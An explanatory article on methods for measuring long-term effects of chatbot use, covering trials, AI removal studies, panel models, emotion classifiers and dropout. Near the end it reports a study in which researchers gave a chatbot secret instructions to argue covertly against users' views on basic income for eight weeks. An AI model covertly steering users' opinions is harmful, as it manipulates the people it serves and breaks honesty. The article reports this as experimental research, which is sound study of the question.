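Suppose daily users of a chatbot are 20 points lonelier than everyone else, but the chatbot did not cause the difference. If it had instead made each of them 5 points less lonely, they would still be 15 points lonelier than everyone else. If the gap exists because newcomers are both lonelier and more likely to use the chatbot daily, comparing newcomers only with newcomers would remove it. But researchers can do this only for differences they have thought of and measured.

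### Assigning the system by chance

If a coin toss decided who got the chatbot, each group would contain about 100 newcomers and 400 others, and both would average about 38. Random assignment also balances the differences nobody thought to measure. It has costs, though. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, compare it with two alternatives and argue for combining all three:

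| Approach | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Can show that a particular feature of a chatbot caused a change | Usually last only weeks; people drop out, or act differently because they know researchers are watching |
| Field studies | Show what many kinds of people do in ordinary use, sometimes over years | Can't separate the system's effect from other events; companies hold most of the data |
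| Simulated users | Can explore harmful situations without exposing anyone to them | Grow unrealistic over long periods; can't reveal risks missing from the model's training data |

The conclusions a trial can support depend on what its comparison group does. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people grew closer to the chatbot whether or not it knew anything about them. Without a version that knew nothing about them, the researchers might have attributed an effect of repetition to personalisation. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had their comparison group play word games for three weeks so that both groups had a regular task. Four weeks after the trial ended, they checked how much each group still used the chatbot or word games it had been given, which is a more direct test of habit than asking people whether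 they feel hooked.

Researchers can also assign several doses, as Kirk and colleagues did with warmth. People found a moderate setting most engaging, which a trial with only a cold chatbot and a very warm one would not have shown. The researchers have to set the dose themselves. When participants choose how many minutes to spend, as they did in the MIT and OpenAI trial, those who choose more may already differ from those who choose less, which is the same problem that arises with newcomers.

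### Taking the system away

To measure whether an effect persists, researchers have to remove the system and keep observing. Suppose Marta's company gives a randomly chosen half of its staff a drafting assistant for three months and then withdraws it. During those months and afterward, researchers count how many of the staff's requests to colleagues are polite.

| | Before | During use | A month after removal |
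|---|---|---|---|
| Staff with the assistant | 60% | 48% | 54% |
| Staff without it | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Difference | 0 points | 11 points | 6 points |

The assistant lowered politeness by 11 points, and 6 of those points (about 55%) remained a month later. Because the requests were addressed to people, the 11 points also measure how much the effect carried over from using the assistant to communicating with people. Without a comparison group, the researchers would have seen a 12-point fall and a 6-point recovery and put persistence at 50%, because they would have attributed to the assistant a one-point dip that occurred in both groups.

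A persistence figure is much less certain than the two effects used to calculate it. If each effect has a margin of error of 4 points, and the errors are independent, the share that persists could be anywhere from less than a fifth of the original effect to all of it. A single follow-up also can't show whether a habit is fading or fixed. If the effect kept shrinking at the same rate, it would be about 3 points after another month and 2 a month later, whereas with a fixed habit it would stay at 6. Habits can also return when people go back to the setting where they formed them, so the researchers would learn more if they gave participants the assistant back for a day at the end of the study.

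Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 Americans to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day before the trial, mostly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 SD and saw people in person more often. Some participants asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking a chatbot. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD.

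If giving up AI caused that improvement, at least some of AI's effect on these people was reversible within two weeks. But the later figure is an imperfect measure of persistence, because the two-week group said they were still using AI less than the other group. Participants also knew what they had given up, so those who went two weeks without a chatbot may have made a point of seeing friends. The sample included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably left out those who would have missed it most.

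The time since people last used a system also matters. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, tested whether talking avatars, one of them a beluga whale, could persuade people to choose greener products. About two months later, people assigned to the whale still made greener choices than people who had talked to nobody. But there was another session in between, so the result can't show that the effect of the first conversation lasted two months. Only 287 of the 576 participants returned, and a software fault erased many of the records from the middle session.

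Removing an automated system does not always reverse its effects. In the X experiment, switching the algorithmic feed on shifted political opinions, but switching it off did not shift them back. Researchers who test only removal could therefore find no change and wrongly conclude that the system had no effect. Measuring both effects requires one group that starts using the system and another that stops, each with its own comparison group.

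### Rollouts and outages

Employers seldom let researchers take a tool away from half the staff, but they often introduce one in stages, as the software company did with its support agents. Researchers can then compare staff who have the tool with those still waiting for it. This comparison is possible only until everyone has the tool, so a six-month rollout provides little evidence about its effects in the third year.

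Outages remove the assistant briefly and without planning, as happened when the same agents kept up their faster pace without it. A few hours are enough to test whether someone has learned a skill, but not how long they would keep it.

### Following people who choose for themselves

Researchers who can't assign a system or remove it often survey the same people repeatedly. A common analysis, the cross-lagged panel model, predicts later loneliness from earlier loneliness and earlier use:

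Lonelinessₜ₊₁ = a·Lonelinessₜ + b·Useₜ + error

If b is above zero, use appears to cause loneliness, because the use came first and the model controls for how lonely people already were. A second equation predicts later use.

Adjusting for people's initial loneliness is less reliable than it looks, because a survey records how they feel at one moment. Suppose Marta and her colleague Tom both score 50 on a loneliness scale in January, where higher scores mean lonelier. Marta usually scores 30 but has just quarrelled with her sister, while Tom usually scores 70 but has had a good month. Tom, who is lonely most of the time, uses a chatbot far more. By May both have returned to their usual scores. In the data, they started out equally lonely, and the one who used the chatbot more became lonelier while the other became less lonely.

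The cross-lagged panel model very often seems to indicate causal effects that don't exist. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* reports that the model produced significant "causal" effects for 98% of randomly chosen pairs of variables that came from a large survey and had correlations between 0.20 and 0.70. Simulations in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* show that the model also sometimes underestimates real effects.

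A newer version estimates each person's usual level and tests whether unusually heavy use precedes unusual loneliness in the same person. This avoids the error in the example of Marta and Tom, but it needs at least three surveys. *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* points out that the method still can't account for other causes that change over time, such as a divorce. Folk and Dunn asked about some of these causes in their year-long panel. According to Hedrih, major life events such as a move or a break-up did not predict more chatbot use later, so they are a less likely explanation for the link with loneliness.

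Even a long study may not reveal which change came first. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users of Character.AI twice, about a year apart. People who were heavily engaged at the start tended to be heavily engaged a year later, and those engaged at the second survey had lower well-being and spent less time with people in person. The researchers see this as support for the idea that chatbots displace human company. But they measured in-person time only in the second survey, alongside later engagement and well-being, so people might equally have turned to the chatbot because they were already seeing less of their friends.

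### Old text, logs and invented users

Dated collections of text or speech, such as the podcasts in which "delve" became more common, are useful because they include material from before a system existed. They can show that a population's language changed and roughly when, but usually not which individuals changed.

Chatbot companies have much more precise records, because their logs contain exactly what Marta typed and when, without relying on her memory. Timing can change what the words mean. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. Ten mentions in one conversation might be curiosity about the subject, but one a week for ten weeks could be a sign of worsening health, and a tool that only counts mentions would treat the two alike.

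Logs have gaps, too. If Marta switches to a rival chatbot, her log looks as though she has stopped using chatbots, and it never records how she speaks to her sister. Outside researchers usually can't see the logs, so they can't check a company's analysis or study questions the company would rather avoid. Some now ask users to donate their chat histories, which lets them get data without relying on the company. But this brings back self-selection, since people with embarrassing conversations are presumably less willing to share them.

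Simulated users avoid the privacy problem because a language model plays the person. Researchers can also run risky conversations, such as one with a chatbot that encourages delusions, without endangering anyone. But most simulations cover only a few sessions, and a model asked to play a member of a demographic group may rely on stereotypes.

### Reading emotion from words

Many studies of emotional expression depend on software that labels text as angry, sad or happy. Developers usually check the labels against the judgement of human readers, who don't know what the writer meant.

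Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, compared the emotions writers said they had expressed with the emotions readers perceived. They collected 7,200 social media posts, each with a picture and labelled by its writer. Three readers then tried to identify the writer's label for each of 1,440 posts. The researchers scored them with F1, which reaches 1 only if a reader finds every post that expresses an emotion and flags no others. Individual readers averaged 0.47 and a trained model scored 0.51. Readers agreed with one another more than with the writers, scoring 0.57, so agreement between readers can make a measure look more accurate than it is.

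The gap is wider for some aspects of feeling than for others. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on observers' labels and compared their predictions with speakers' reports of their own emotions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the models scored about 0.3 for how pleasant the feeling was and about 0 for how worked up the speaker felt. The score for pleasantness rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when the subject mattered personally to the speaker.

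Random errors mostly blur a trend, but errors that differ between groups can create one. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, used 1.7 million posts from a site where people tag their own mood. Every type of classifier they tested made more errors on men's posts than on women's. If a classifier misses a share e of women's emotional posts and a larger share, e + Δ, of men's, a group of women will appear more emotional than an equally emotional group of men by

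k = (1 − e) / (1 − e − Δ) − 1

With hypothetical error rates of 20% for women and 28% for men, k is 0.80/0.72 − 1, or about 11%. In the real data, k exceeded 10% for nearly half of the combinations of classifier and mood, and reached as high as 50%. But these figures compare all women with all men. If a platform's users went from 50% to 60% women, the hypothetical error rates would raise the measured emotion by only about 1%. This kind of bias could explain a small trend on a large platform, but is unlikely to explain a doubling of angry posts.

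Mitchell and colleagues raise a similar concern about software that estimates loneliness or depression from what people write. Someone who never mentions feeling depressed may still be depressed, and a measure developed in one culture may not work in another.

### Answers, dropouts and moving targets

Asking people directly avoids some of these errors but adds others. In the removal trial, the two-week group later reported spending clearly less time on AI than the one-day group. Among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference was much smaller and not statistically significant. People may have misremembered, or reported how much they intended to use AI rather than how much they did. Logs are usually a better measure of behaviour than self-reports, but researchers have to rely on self-reports for loneliness because no log records it.

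People also drop out of long studies, often not at random. In the invented politeness study, suppose that a month after the assistant was removed, the least polite fifth of the staff who had used it were polite in 30% of requests and the rest in 60%, for an average of 54%. If the least polite fifth skipped the final survey, the researchers would measure 60%, the same as in the comparison group, and wrongly conclude that no effect had persisted.

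Real dropout can be just as lopsided. Only 439 of the 1,182 Character.AI users returned after a year, mostly because the others had left the website where they were recruited. Heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this by estimating each person's chance of returning, but such a correction can't account for reasons nobody recorded. In the removal trial, 26% of the one-day group did not complete the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, who had up to $80 at stake for complying. Zhao and colleagues report that the results were similar after adjusting for the uneven dropout.

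Participants who know that researchers are watching may behave better than usual or give the answers they think the researchers want. That is one reason the comparison group in the removal trial gave up AI for a day instead of carrying on as normal. Both groups could then feel they had taken part in the same experiment, although their experiences still differed because the other group gave up AI for two weeks.

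Long surveys also risk false positives because they tend to measure many outcomes. If a system has no effect on any of 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Researchers can guard against this by naming their main outcomes in advance and requiring stronger evidence for the rest. Zhao and colleagues named loneliness as a main outcome in advance, and their adjustment raised the p-value for in-person contact from 0.019 to 0.037, still below 0.05.

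The system may change during a study. Zhang and colleagues collected their data between September 2024 and May 2026 and could not tell how Character.AI had changed its models or moderation in that time. They also asked people to choose a single main purpose for using chatbots in the first survey but to rate several in the second, so the answers are not directly comparable. In a randomised trial, an update affects everyone using the system at once and doesn't make the comparison unfair, but the result becomes an average over two versions of the chatbot.

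### Whether exposure adds up

Long trials can test whether multiplying the effect of one session by a year of use gives a sound estimate of long-run change, but they are rare. For one such trial, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service, which gave them control over the system and its logs. They had 3,160 people use it for four weeks before the experiment began.

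For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation shifted it by 0.36. These shifts correspond to changes of 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The 1-point change was too small to distinguish from zero.

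After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered an argument about basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the group still never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Dividing the effect by the extra share of people reached (0.034/0.51) gives about 0.07 SD for those people, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is also a weaker argument than a whole discussion, and the covert chatbot's sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

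The timing favoured the open conversation because participants answered immediately after it, whereas some had heard the covert arguments weeks earlier. Fading of the covert effect probably explains only part of the gap. In an earlier test on the same service, a chatbot that praised social media shifted opinion by 0.168 SD, and 0.101 SD, or about 60%, remained three weeks later. At that rate, the open conversation's effect would fall from 0.36 SD to about 0.22 SD in three weeks, which is still several times the covert effect.

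Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect was growing. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as people whose chats had offered the fewest (an average of 1.87 versus 0.78), but their opinions shifted no further. This comparison is weak evidence that the effect doesn't accumulate, because if every conversation had added the same small amount, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 SD, which could easily have gone undetected.

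The experiment shows that we can't estimate the effect of months of ordinary use by multiplying the effect of one session devoted to a subject, because that subject may hardly come up in ordinary use. The experiment is a poorer guide to habits such as leaving out "please", which Marta does dozens of times a day.
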